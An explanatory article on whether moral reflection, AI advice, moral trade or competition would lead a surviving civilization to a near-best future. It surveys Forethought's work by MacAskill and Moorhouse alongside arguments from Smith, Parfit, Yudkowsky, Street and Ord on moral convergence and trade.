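# Would moral reflection, AI advice, trade or competition lead a surviving civilization to a near-best future?

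## What a near-best future is, and what might lead a civilization to one

Humanity may avoid extinction, grow very rich and powerful, and still end up with a future far worse than the one it could have had. Philosophers who study the long-run future ask how likely a surviving civilization is to reach a near-best future without anyone making a special effort to aim for it. A near-best future is one that achieves most of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. Optimists point to four forces that might bring one about: moral reflection that leads people to agree on the right views, advice from AI systems, trade between groups with different values, and competition that rewards good values.

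Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Their August 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, *No Easy Eutopia*, defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future achieves at least half of that future's value, and a "near-best" future at least nine tenths. The difference between those thresholds matters little to the debate over the four forces, so "near-best" here covers anything above a half.

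Saying that a future is half as good as the best one requires a scale, and Forethought defines one using gambles. Near-term extinction has a value of zero. A future is worth half as much as the best one if having it for certain is exactly as good as an even chance between the best one and extinction. This method works for any moral view whose ranking of uncertain outcomes obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which require, among other things, that the view can compare any two prospects. Some reasonable moral views break those axioms, and for them percentages of the best future's value have no exact meaning.

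### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe, meaning a near-total loss of the future's value. Such a catastrophe could be extinction, or a takeover by AI systems that leaves some humans alive but creates nothing worthwhile. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best feasible value.

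MacAskill gives an example, with numbers close to his own views, in which the chance of survival is 80% and flourishing is 10%. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two points. Raising flourishing to its maximum, with survival still at 80%, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general, if S is the chance of survival and F is flourishing, perfecting flourishing gains S(1 − F) and perfecting survival gains F(1 − S). The gain from flourishing is therefore larger whenever S is greater than F.

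The comparison measures how much there is to gain, but not how hard it would be to gain any of it. MacAskill regards the question of difficulty as the weakest point in his case for working on flourishing. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that launched the series, he also concedes that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely.

A world can score low on flourishing and still be very pleasant. Medieval people told stories of Cockaigne, a land of endless food and permanent youth, and MacAskill says in the same post that a medieval peasant would probably mistake a rich country today for it. Rich countries are still far from perfect, and he suspects that what people now imagine as utopia would fall short in the same way.

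### The narrow target

How low flourishing is likely to be depends partly on how many futures are near-best, meaning that they achieve most of the feasible value. The narrow-target premise is that, without a serious, coordinated effort to promote the best outcome, only a small fraction of the futures a surviving civilization is likely to reach are near-best. This is a strong claim, as MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate with a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them happy, at peace, and free to do nearly anything that harms nobody, and the Earth is a natural paradise. If the premise is right, even this may achieve only a small share of the feasible value, perhaps because the civilization stays small when it could have filled a galaxy, or because its inhabitants make a moral mistake they never notice.

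A toy model from the Forethought essay illustrates the premise. Suppose that a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each of which falls at random between 0 and 1. The average factor scores 0.5, but the average product is one half to the fifth power, about 0.03. A future that beats three quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one that beats all but one in a thousand scores about 0.48. A typical future in the model scores fairly well on several factors but has little value once they are multiplied. The model is not evidence for the premise, because the result would be different if the factors were added or if high scores tended to occur together.

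Someone who accepts the premise should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over the certainty of many futures that look wonderful. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this does not mean one should take such a gamble, since it may be very wrong to run that kind of risk on other people's behalf. Many readers will still find the premise hard to accept. The debate over the four forces assumes it, because otherwise a civilization would have a good chance of reaching a near-best future by luck, without help from any of them.

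Even if a near-best future is a narrow target, a civilization could hit it because people aim at it, or because some process pushes them there without anyone intending it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with flight. Almost no way of shaping metal yields a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Almost no genome of a given length codes for a working wing, yet wings evolved more than once because natural selection kept the variants that helped animals to reproduce.

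### The four forces

Reflection here means thinking through one's moral views with better information, more time and fewer errors. Much moral disagreement may be disagreement about facts. For example, two people can disagree about euthanasia only because they expect legalising it to have different consequences. If most moral disagreement is like that, a civilization that learned enough would come to share one moral view, and if that view were correct, it could try to produce the best future directly.

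AI systems might greatly speed this up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of reflections that simulate how they would think after millions of years, with various starting points and methods. They also expect AI systems to eventually reason about ethics better than any human and find arguments that no human would have thought of. But people might not ask for such advice, or take it.

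Trade offers some hope even if people never agree. Groups that care about different things can each give up what they value less for what they value more. A small group might get most of what it wants from a majority that hardly minds. Philosophers call an exchange a moral trade when it leaves the world better by each party's own moral view.

Competition would work without anyone's agreement, and probably more slowly. Some values lead the people who hold them to save more, have more children or plan further ahead, and over many generations those people come to control more of the world. A civilization could drift toward a near-best future if the values that spread were also the right ones. But whether a value spreads may have nothing to do with whether it is correct.

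### What people must believe, and what they must want

All four forces depend on people having accurate moral beliefs and the motivation to act on them, and people can have one without the other. For example, people come to think that they ought to give money to charity and still don't. On a larger scale, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, describes a dictator with permanent control of the world who learns what is morally valuable but does not care. Motivation without accurate beliefs can do as much damage. Suppose that a generous and hard-working civilization decides that only pleasure matters and fills its galaxies with machines in permanent bliss. If a good life also requires knowledge, friendship and autonomy, that future lacks almost everything of value.

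Reflection and AI advice lead directly to a near-best future only if they produce widespread convergence, in which most people with power reach accurate moral views and are motivated to act on them. Trade might get there from partial convergence, in which only a minority with some power does both. The Forethought essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse sets the lower limit for that minority at about one person in a million, weighting people by the power they have. Both definitions assume that no earlier event has already put the best futures out of reach.

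Someone strongly confident in widespread convergence expects almost anyone in good conditions to discover what is valuable and then want to bring it about. That would include a world dictator, so it would hardly matter who held power. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

The kind of motivation matters too. Philosophers distinguish wanting the good *de re* (roughly, "of the thing itself") from wanting it *de dicto* ("of what is said"). In an example from Forethought, Alice wants to help the poor, fight racism or support a friend, and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she wants the good de re, meaning that she wants particular things she already takes to be good. If she would switch, she wants it de dicto, meaning that she wants whatever turns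 out to be good, and so she has a reason to find out what that is. Convergence as MacAskill and Moorhouse define it requires the de dicto kind because the target is narrow. People who care only for their present causes will hit it only if those causes happen to be the right ones, while people who want whatever is good can change course when they learn they were wrong.

Talk of accurate moral views seems to assume moral realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks about them. Antirealists deny this. MacAskill writes in realist language, partly because it is simpler and partly because he tends to think about ethics that way, but he holds that an antirealist can usually translate. Where the realist speaks of the correct moral view, the antirealist can speak of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. The translation changes the question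 a little, because those preferences may differ from person to person, while the correct moral view would be the same for everybody. The antirealist's worry is that the rest of the world will end up somewhere she would not endorse, however carefully everyone reflects.

Researchers at Forethought suggest that people who find the idea of moral truth confused can also treat the dispute as one about predictions. Would humans, aliens and AI systems, starting from very different places, arrive at the same moral views under the right conditions, or would only beings that start close together do so? And would one endorse the views they agreed on?

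### How the question developed

The question grew out of work on existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that utilitarians who add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live should put reducing that risk before everything else. He also defended a rule of thumb, Maxipok, under which people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule does not distinguish between futures that avoid catastrophe, so it makes most sense if they differ little in value. Bostrom gave one reason to think so in a passing remark, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". That is, many civilizations that became good enough would move ever closer to the best path.

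In a February 2013 blog post, *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano distinguished two stories he often heard about how the future could turn out well. In one, self-interested people bargain with each other and create a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world good. He put more weight on the altruists. He argued that self-interested people have little reason to create large populations or to make sure that new kinds of minds can enjoy their lives, and he thought altruists would be responsible for most of the future's value even if they controlled 1% of its resources. He was hopeful about their influence because he expected selection to favour patience, so that those who care about the far future would eventually shape it.

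A commenter doubted that human values would last long enough for this to happen. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, a problem his post had not addressed. He expected people to handle it, but explained that by "expect" he meant a probability above 50%, not 90%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse took up both men's hopes in an August 2025 Forethought essay, now with the narrow target as an explicit premise. They conclude that widespread convergence is unlikely, and that the most promising route is partial convergence followed by trade, as long as power is not concentrated in a few hands and threats do not undermine the bargaining. The arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the value of the future, given survival, from under 1% of what it might be to between 5% and 10%. Forethought returned to Bostrom's remark in January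 2026 with *Beyond Existential Risk*, which rejects the idea that surviving civilizations would all settle into one near-best form. It argues that people in the future could fail to work out what is valuable, or could work it out and follow their own interests or some ideology instead.

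## Philosophical arguments over whether moral views converge on reflection

Anyone who expects reflection to bring people to the right moral view has to explain why people who start with different views would end up with the same one. Most explanations appeal either to mistakes that reflection would correct or to something that all rational beings share.

### The case for convergence

Some moral disagreement comes from error. People can be wrong about the facts, as in the dispute over euthanasia, or reason badly from principles they share. Researchers at Forethought call a reasoning error "transparent" if the person who made it would see it once somebody pointed it out. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* uses the term "Convergence Thesis" for the claim that reasonable people could in principle settle most apparent moral disputes by argument. Professional philosophers look for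 reasoning errors and still disagree about ethics, so any errors that divide them must be hard to find.

Even where people agree, the agreement may be shallow. People of almost every outlook want health, wealth and freedom, because these help with almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well, and someone who thinks that a good life consists of having one's preferences satisfied will both want to cure diseases. Forethought argues that much better technology would lead them to want different things. The hedonist might eventually remake human life into something like uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the other person might find worse than an ordinary life. They would agree on the first improvements but eventually disagree, and a future that is near-best for one would not be near-best for the other.

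The philosopher Michael Smith offered a deeper reason to expect agreement in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). He wanted to show that morality could be objective without adding mysterious moral properties to the natural world, and he started from the idea that we can criticise desires as well as beliefs. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) explains that, on Smith's account, fully rational deliberators have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options properly, avoiding mistakes about means and ends, and not suffering from depression or apathy. It does not include reaching any particular conclusion, because that would make convergence true by definition and therefore uninformative.

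Two people might meet all these conditions and still want different things. Smith thought that their desires would then be arbitrary, and that what was right would vary from person to person. He therefore added that a state of the world is desirable only if everyone whose beliefs and desires had survived all reasoned criticism would converge on wanting it. Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) recalled that this requirement was attractive because it ruled out relativism while relying only on natural facts about what people would want. But the requirement might be one that nothing meets, so Smith needed evidence that rational people would agree. He found some in history, where he thought that moral argument had tended to end in agreement.

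On Smith's account, nothing is right or wrong if even one fully rational person would not share the desire. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* discusses the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason to avoid harming people outside his organisation. If such a man could be fully rational, Smith would have to conclude that there are no moral facts.

Sobel begins his objections by asking how specific the shared desires must be. Two people may both want to listen to music or, more specifically, to hear the same Rolling Stones album played very loud. Perhaps all rational beings want to live a good life, but that agreement is too general to settle anything. Agreement on specific things would be interesting but very surprising, since people differ over ice cream and television. Smith replied that tastes are part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker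 can agree that he would have a reason to go to the wine bar if he preferred wine.

Sobel thinks that this works for tastes but not for ideals. People who oppose cruelty want not to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. Others want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about it, though they don't think morality requires this of anyone. Smith's full convergence would require rational people to agree on which of their preferences are mere tastes, and then to share all their ideals, including personal ones. Sobel also rejects the worry about arbitrariness. Philosophers who follow David Hume believe that a person's projects give her reasons even though she could rationally have had different projects, and Smith cannot simply assume that they are wrong.

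Smith has since given up the argument, calling the book's answer mistaken and its approach a dead end. He still thinks that morality is objective, but he now argues for this from what an agent is, a being that can know the world and satisfy its desires in it. He believes that being an agent is enough to place someone under deontological requirements, which are duties about how to act. Even if he is right, duties that bind every agent would probably leave open how best to use a distant galaxy.

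In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism support the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. Agreement between traditions that began far apart may be evidence that the shared principles are true. But Parfit revised each theory along the way, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than if the original versions had agreed. His combined theory also relies on a judgment about which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them, so two people could accept the theory and still disagree about which futures are best.

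### Coherent extrapolated volition

If people would agree after reflection, a powerful AI system could in principle work out what they would agree on and act on it now. The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as the goal for a superintelligent system in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, partly because he did not think its programmers deserved more say than anyone else.

He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI system would apply this idea to everybody, predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would also take account of how people want their own wishes extrapolated.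 If someone hates a rival but wishes he didn't, for example, the system would give the hatred little weight.

Yudkowsky allowed that people's extrapolated wishes might not agree. He proposed measuring their "spread" (how unpredictable they are), "muddle" (how far a person's wishes contradict each other) and "distance" (how hard they would be to explain to the person as she is now). Coherence depends on how many people share a wish, how strongly they hold it and how muddled it is, so a firm preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. He thought the system should leave options open where people's wishes remain unpredictable, and that the project should fail visibly and safely if those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all.

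The amount of agreement required also depends on the action. The system would need little agreement to prevent a specific disaster but a great deal to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to urge everyone to fill their lives with them. He later explained, in a remark quoted on the LessWrong forum's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that the system should act only on the coherent parts of what people would want.

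These rules sensibly protect against error, but under the narrow-target premise they limit what the proposal can achieve. A system that needs strong agreement before steering anyone toward a near-best future would often do no more than prevent catastrophes. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rules within two days of writing them, because rules that require compromise are hard to replace with better ones. He wanted the first version of the system to find out what procedure humanity would prefer. He also admitted that different starting procedures might each lead to a different final procedure that met its own standards. And he thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand moral theory for everybody to discover.

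### The dilemma

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are more pessimistic. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, the post that introduced their essay, argues that widespread convergence is unlikely whether or not there are moral truths. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Moral realism is either true or false.
2. If it is true, the correct moral view probably lies far from what people now want, and would strike most of them as alien.
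3. People who learn an alien moral truth may have little motivation to act on it, and people who fear that it would change them may choose not to learn it.
4. If realism is false, a person can only hope that others will come to share the view that she would endorse herself.
5. Because the target is narrow, other people's reflection would have to end in almost exactly the same place as hers.
6. If realism is false, nothing would bring them together so exactly.

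So widespread convergence is unlikely on either assumption.

### If there are moral truths

If moral realism is true, there are moral truths for people to converge on, and Forethought grants that this makes widespread convergence more likely. But if those truths do not depend on what anyone wants, people may not like them or be motivated to act on them.

How serious this is depends on how moral belief relates to motivation, which philosophers disagree about. Internalists hold that moral judgements motivate by their nature, so a person who really comes to believe that stealing is wrong becomes more averse to stealing, other things being equal. On this view, anyone who learned the correct morality would feel some pull to act on it. But the pull could be weaker than self-interest, and people who expected to feel it might prefer not to learn the correct morality. Forethought suggests that something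 like this may explain why people dislike lectures about their duty to give to charity.

Avoiding the moral truth is probably easier for one generation than for many. Children who grow up where some people already hold the correct view may hear it before they have much to lose by believing it, unless parents or governments keep it from them. So if internalism is true, avoidance could delay convergence for a long time without preventing it, as long as nobody makes irreversible decisions in the meantime.

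Externalists hold that people can have a moral belief without being motivated to act on it. On this view, everyone could agree that they ought to use most of their resources in some strange way and feel no inclination to do it. Much then depends on how many people want the good de dicto, meaning they want to do whatever turns out to be good, since only they would change course when their beliefs changed. Forethought gives the example of a man buying a birthday present for his partner. He may suspect that after countless years of ethical thought he would see no justification for putting her interests above a stranger's, but few people in his position would skip the present for that reason.

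The claim that moral truth would be alien is the weakest step on this side of the argument. Most realists treat carefully considered moral intuitions as evidence about what is right. If those intuitions were wildly unreliable, these realists would have no way to reach moral knowledge. If they are fairly reliable, the truth should at least roughly resemble what people already believe. But a theory might agree with common sense about murder and promises and still have surprising implications for artificial minds or the size of future populations, topics on which people have weak intuitions and have thought little.

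### If there are none

Under antirealism, what is good depends on what people want, so people who want different things have no shared moral truth to converge on. On the simplest subjectivist view, one outcome is better than another for me if I prefer it. Accurate convergence would then require everyone else to come to share my present preferences, and there is no realistic hope of that. Even two similar people have different preferences, since each wants to avoid starving much more than he wants people in general to avoid it.

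A more careful subjectivist appeals instead to the preferences a person would have after reflection, when people who disagree today might agree. Forethought objects that moral views have what it calls free parameters, which are choices that a moral view requires but that nothing outside a person's own attitudes can settle.

Suppose two people both become hedonistic utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little suffering in the world as possible. They agree far more than people do today, but they still have to decide what exactly pleasure is, and which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently. Even if they agree that running the right computation is enough to produce pleasure, they must choose from an enormous range of possible experiences, most of which no one has ever had. A realist can say that one of these experiences really is the best, but on antirealism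 nothing about the experiences determines how good they are, so each person has only her own reactions to go on. Shared human preferences could hardly settle the choice, because evolution did not give anyone preferences about minds of this kind. Forethought compares the chance that two such people would happen to agree to the chance that they would pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

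If the two utilitarians regard each other's favourite experiences as nearly as good as their own, they lose little by disagreeing. But if each thinks the other's choice is worth a hundredth as much, a future that is perfect by one's standards has almost no value by the other's. Someone who rejects utilitarianism must also decide which theory of welfare is right, whether knowledge or nature has value apart from anyone's welfare, how to weigh these goods against each other, and whether having more of one of them adds less and less value.

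The philosopher Sharon Street defends a general version of this picture. She argues that things are valuable only from the standpoint of a creature that already values something, and that what the creature has reason to do follows from its own values and the facts. She accepts that a perfectly consistent being could still value things we find horrifying. On her view, becoming more consistent and better informed would correct a person's mistakes by that person's own standards, but would not by itself give them anyone else's standards.

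### Choosing how to reflect

There are also different ways to reflect. An antirealist cannot judge them by how reliably they find the right answer, because on her view an answer is right only because the method produced it.

Knowing all the facts would correct many of a person's moral mistakes, but it would not settle what she should do when two of her own values conflict. Suppose she cares about her family and also about strangers. She could know exactly what each choice would do for whom and still not know how much more her daughter should count. She may also settle the conflict differently depending on the order in which she learns things, such as whether she spends years raising children before or after working in famine relief.

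She could choose the method she trusts at the moment. But people are as divided about how to think as about what to value. Some give up an intuition as soon as it conflicts with a simple principle, while others give up the principle. She might also be wrong to trust the method, and if her present trust settles the question, she can't find that out. Or she could choose the method her reflective self would approve. This is circular, because she needs a method to find out what that self is like, and almost any method can turn her into someone who approves of it, as a cult's training does to its members.

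Reflection is still useful despite these difficulties. Many ways of reflecting may all reject some futures, such as one devoted to torture, and a person can reasonably trust her better-informed self over her present self on many questions. But a near-best future requires much more exact agreement than agreement about what to avoid, and a person's own method of reflection may not settle which future that is, even for her.

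### Views that wander

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an analogy to show how reflection could drive moral views apart. Two people start in the same spot. If each walks ten metres in any direction, they are still close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction leaves them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, and that may be the only reason people agree today.

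In a simple model, a moral view is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each question on which views can differ, and reflection moves the point by many small random steps. After a time t, the position along each dimension has a variance of σ²t, where σ measures how quickly views wander, so the typical (root mean square) distance from the start is σ√(dt). If two views start together and wander independently, their variances add, and the typical distance between them is σ√(2dt), which is √2, or about 1.41, times the distance of either one from the start. Both distances grow with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves the two views ten times as far apart.

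Views diverge more slowly in this model than the walking picture suggests. People who walk in straight lines and go 16,000 times as far (roughly the ratio of a hundred miles to ten metres) end up 16,000 times as far apart, while random wanderers who take 16,000 times as many steps end up only about 130 times as far apart. When a reader of the post questioned the original diagram's use of two dimensions, Moorhouse agreed that the choice was arbitrary and replied that views move apart faster when there are more dimensions, as the formula shows.

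The assumption that arguments do not pull views toward the truth matters much more. In the model, a view is as likely to move away from the truth as toward it, however good the arguments are. The model therefore cannot be evidence against convergence, because it assumes that nothing draws views together. Suppose instead that each view still wanders but also moves toward one fixed point, closing a fraction k of the remaining distance in each unit of time. The typical distance between two views then levels off at σ√(d/k). Any pull, however weak, eventually limits the distance between views, but a pull a hundred times weaker leaves a final gap ten times wider.

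The same reader made the related point that even a slow, steady pull toward better moral views could eventually have a large effect. Moorhouse replied that this pull depends on better views being more persuasive on average, and that bad views might spread more easily even among people who reason very well. The pull could also be toward the wrong point, for instance if all human minds share the same bias, and people would then converge without becoming accurate. If antirealism is true, each person may have their own fixed point, and reflection would leave people as far apart as their fixed points are.

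### Middle positions, and how exact agreement must be

The dilemma between realism and antirealism leaves out some views, such as Smith's in 1994, which fits neither side neatly. He thought that moral facts depend on what rational agents would want, which sounds antirealist, but also that they are the same for everyone. If all rational agents did share these desires, there would be one moral truth for everyone, and it would motivate them because their own desires would constitute it, so both halves of the dilemma would fail. Forethought briefly replies to views of this kind that people suspicious of objective morality have no better reason to accept an objectively correct way of idealizing their preferences. Smith would answer that the standards for idealizing preferences come from rational agency itself. But he has not yet shown that those standards are strong enough to produce agreement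 about the best futures, and he now rejects his earlier attempt.

Another middle position, and a common one, is that humans would converge with one another because they share human nature, while aliens and AI systems would reach different views. Forethought thinks this is less plausible than either almost no convergence or very broad convergence that includes aliens and AI systems. If the target is as narrow as the premise holds, human nature is too vague to guide everyone to it. Only something outside human nature could do that, and it should then guide other minds too.

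The strength of this argument depends on how much disagreement a near-best future can tolerate. Suppose that the value of the future depends on twenty independent questions, and that after reflection two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each. They have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all twenty. If any disagreement would remove most of the value, reflection has mostly failed despite the high rate of agreement on each question. But if a future can be near-best with up to two disagreements, the chance of success rises to about 68%. The questions would probably not be independent either, since people who reason alike about pain are likely to reason alike about pleasure. A defender of human convergence can therefore accept most of what MacAskill and Moorhouse say about free parameters and deny that each one matters so much. The antirealist side of the argument thus depends more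 on the narrow-target premise than on the metaethics.

### The realist's best reply

A moral realist can accept that the truth might surprise people and still expect most of them to move towards it. In other subjects, people who start far apart often end up agreeing because the evidence favours one answer. If the arguments for the correct moral view are much stronger than those for its rivals, the random walk is the wrong model, and reflection with better tools should make people more likely to move towards the correct view.

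Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) raises a well-known objection to this. Evolution shaped many of our moral attitudes by favouring those that helped our ancestors to reproduce. If there are moral truths independent of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to them. A realist can answer that people also reason about ethics, and that reasoning, though it evolved for other purposes, has led them to mathematical truths that were no use to their ancestors. But reasoning needs premises, and in ethics many of them come from the attitudes that evolution shaped.

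A stronger reply would explain how people could learn moral truths other than through inherited attitudes, and why those truths would motivate them. One view discussed in the Forethought essay does both. It holds that goodness is a property of certain conscious experiences, and that having such an experience inclines a person to believe it is good. People would then learn what is valuable much as they learn what red looks like. Motivation would be less of a problem too, since people generally want more of an experience that seems good to them. Aliens and AI systems could learn the same thing if they could have the same experiences. The hedonistic utilitarians could also settle their disagreement by trying the experiences and comparing them.

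MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this view but do not think anyone should be confident in it. The best experiences may require minds so different from ours that hardly anyone could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat could not find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Someone would then have to create such minds for the minds' own sake, relying on reports from others. The belief that an experience is good could also be just another of its effects on the brain, as an addict's conviction is, so a realist needs some way to distinguish such beliefs from accurate ones.

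People who are unsure which of these positions is right need not act as though convergence were hopeless. If almost nobody's views converge, the future can go well by a person's own standards only if she gains power over it, which seems to give her a reason to seek power. In Forethought's example, someone holds a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. By multiplying her power a hundredfold, she might raise that to a millionth. If instead there is broad convergence, with an 80% chance of survival and flourishing at 10%, she could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by about one part in a hundred thousand. MacAskill and Moorhouse think she could do better than that by devoting her life to it. The comparison supports acting as if convergence is possible, even for someone who thinks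 it fairly unlikely, but it assumes that she cannot gain power on a much larger scale.

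## Trade between value systems: what a minority can gain in theory

If reflection leaves people divided, a minority with accurate moral views might still get much of what it wants through moral trade.

### How moral trade works

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat mainly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will be a vegetarian for as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither changes the other's moral views, but Paul's change of diet raises several hundred dollars a year for people he wants to help, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal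 suffering.

People with opposite views on an issue can trade too. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Because the two donations would cancel out, they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can still appeal to both of them if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as effectively as the other, each thinks the two campaign donations together do as much good as $500 for their own side. Both will then prefer Oxfam if they think a dollar given to it does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own campaign.

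Ord calls exchanges like these, whose results both parties think are morally better, "pure" moral trade. His definition of moral trade also covers any other trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views, as when Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat and the stranger gains only money. Two charities that swap a car for a new website are not engaged in moral trade, even if they disagree about ethics, because the swap depends only on their different needs.

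He pictures the parties' options as points on a graph. A point's height shows how good the option is by one party's moral view, and its distance to the right shows how good it is by the other's. One point is the default, which is what happens if they make no deal. Both parties have a reason to accept any option above and to the right of the default. If no such option exists, they may be able to create one. For example, two people might each plan to spend an afternoon on their own project. They would achieve much more by working together, but each would rather work alone than help with the other's project. They might both agree to toss a coin and work together on the winner's project, or one could help the other in return for a donation to the helper's favourite charity.

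Most moral outlooks allow deals like these. The deals suit consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes and generally don't mind who produces a good outcome. People who believe in strict moral duties can trade as long as the deal doesn't require them to break one. Ord thinks such people may even be better partners, because they keep promises. On most versions of consequentialism, by contrast, someone who faces no penalty and has no reputation to protect ought to break a deal when that does more good.

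### Trust, and what AI could change

Ord finds strikingly little moral trade in the world, and he blames a lack of trust. Paul needs to know that Victoria is making her donations, and she needs to know that he isn't secretly eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust. Receipts, repeated dealings or deposits that a cheat would forfeit can all help with it. Counterfactual trust is harder to establish because it depends on what people would have done without the deal. If Paul would have become a vegetarian next year anyway, Victoria is paying for nothing, and even Paul may not know whether he would have.

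Attempts to organise moral trade on a larger scale have met legal trouble too. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to swap votes. For example, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state would vote for Ralph Nader, and in return a Nader supporter in a swing state would vote for Gore. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, though a federal appeals court later ruled that the practice was legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge offered to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, the commissioners split three to three, and the site closed before anyone could trade.

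MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to remove many of these obstacles. In their Forethought essay, they suggest that superintelligent systems could make iron-clad contracts possible, so that people who don't trust each other could still make deals. Each person could also have huge numbers of AI delegates searching for mutually beneficial trades, using few resources compared with the gains. Such contracts would solve the problem of factual trust. But they wouldn't establish what people would have done without them, so the counterfactual problem would remain unless AI systems could also predict people's choices reliably.

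If making deals becomes easier, who owns resources at the start may matter less. In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that trade moves resources to the people who value them most, whoever owned them first. They note that Rockefeller and Carnegie took an enormous early lead in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. High bargaining costs can interfere with this process, as can splitting ownership among too many people, because each can hold out for a better price. But in a market, valuing something most means being willing to pay the most for it, which depends partly on wealth. Whether a small group could buy the galaxies it wants also depends on what everyone else wants them for.

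### What a mature civilization could still trade

A technologically mature civilization, one that has developed nearly every technology it could, would lose some reasons for trade. For example, investors often trade because they expect different things to happen, and they might disagree less if they all had excellent AI advice. Forethought lists several differences between people that would remain:

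- **Resources.** Some groups may want star systems with rocky planets at a comfortable temperature, while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space.
- **Places.** Some may care especially about our own solar system, and others may be just as happy with a distant galaxy.
- **Time.** Some may want goods soon, perhaps to help people alive now, while others don't mind waiting.
- **Risk.** Even a very advanced civilization may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. People who dislike risk can sell their claims to people who don't mind it.

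Small differences in patience could matter a great deal. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year values a galaxy she will receive in a thousand years at about 1/21,000 of one she receives today, so a patient buyer could buy her claim to it for very little. Forethought expects most of this bargaining to happen before anyone settles much of space, so people would trade claims to galaxies nobody had reached.

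### When the majority is easy to satisfy

Suppose a civilization can reach 100,000 galaxies. A majority owns 99,000 of them, and a minority with accurate moral views owns the other 1,000. The minority holds a linear view, on which twice the resources give twice the value, without limit. Without trade, it achieves 1% of the value it would achieve if it owned everything.

Suppose also that the majority holds a satiable view, which a small share of all resources can satisfy almost fully, and that one galaxy in 1,000, or 100 galaxies, is enough. If the majority keeps its favourite 100, the minority gets the other 99,900, or 99.9% of the maximum. The minority has then gained almost a hundredfold, and the majority has lost almost nothing. Forethought gives the example of a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible.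 The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy within reach, and each group would think the future nearly as good as it could be.

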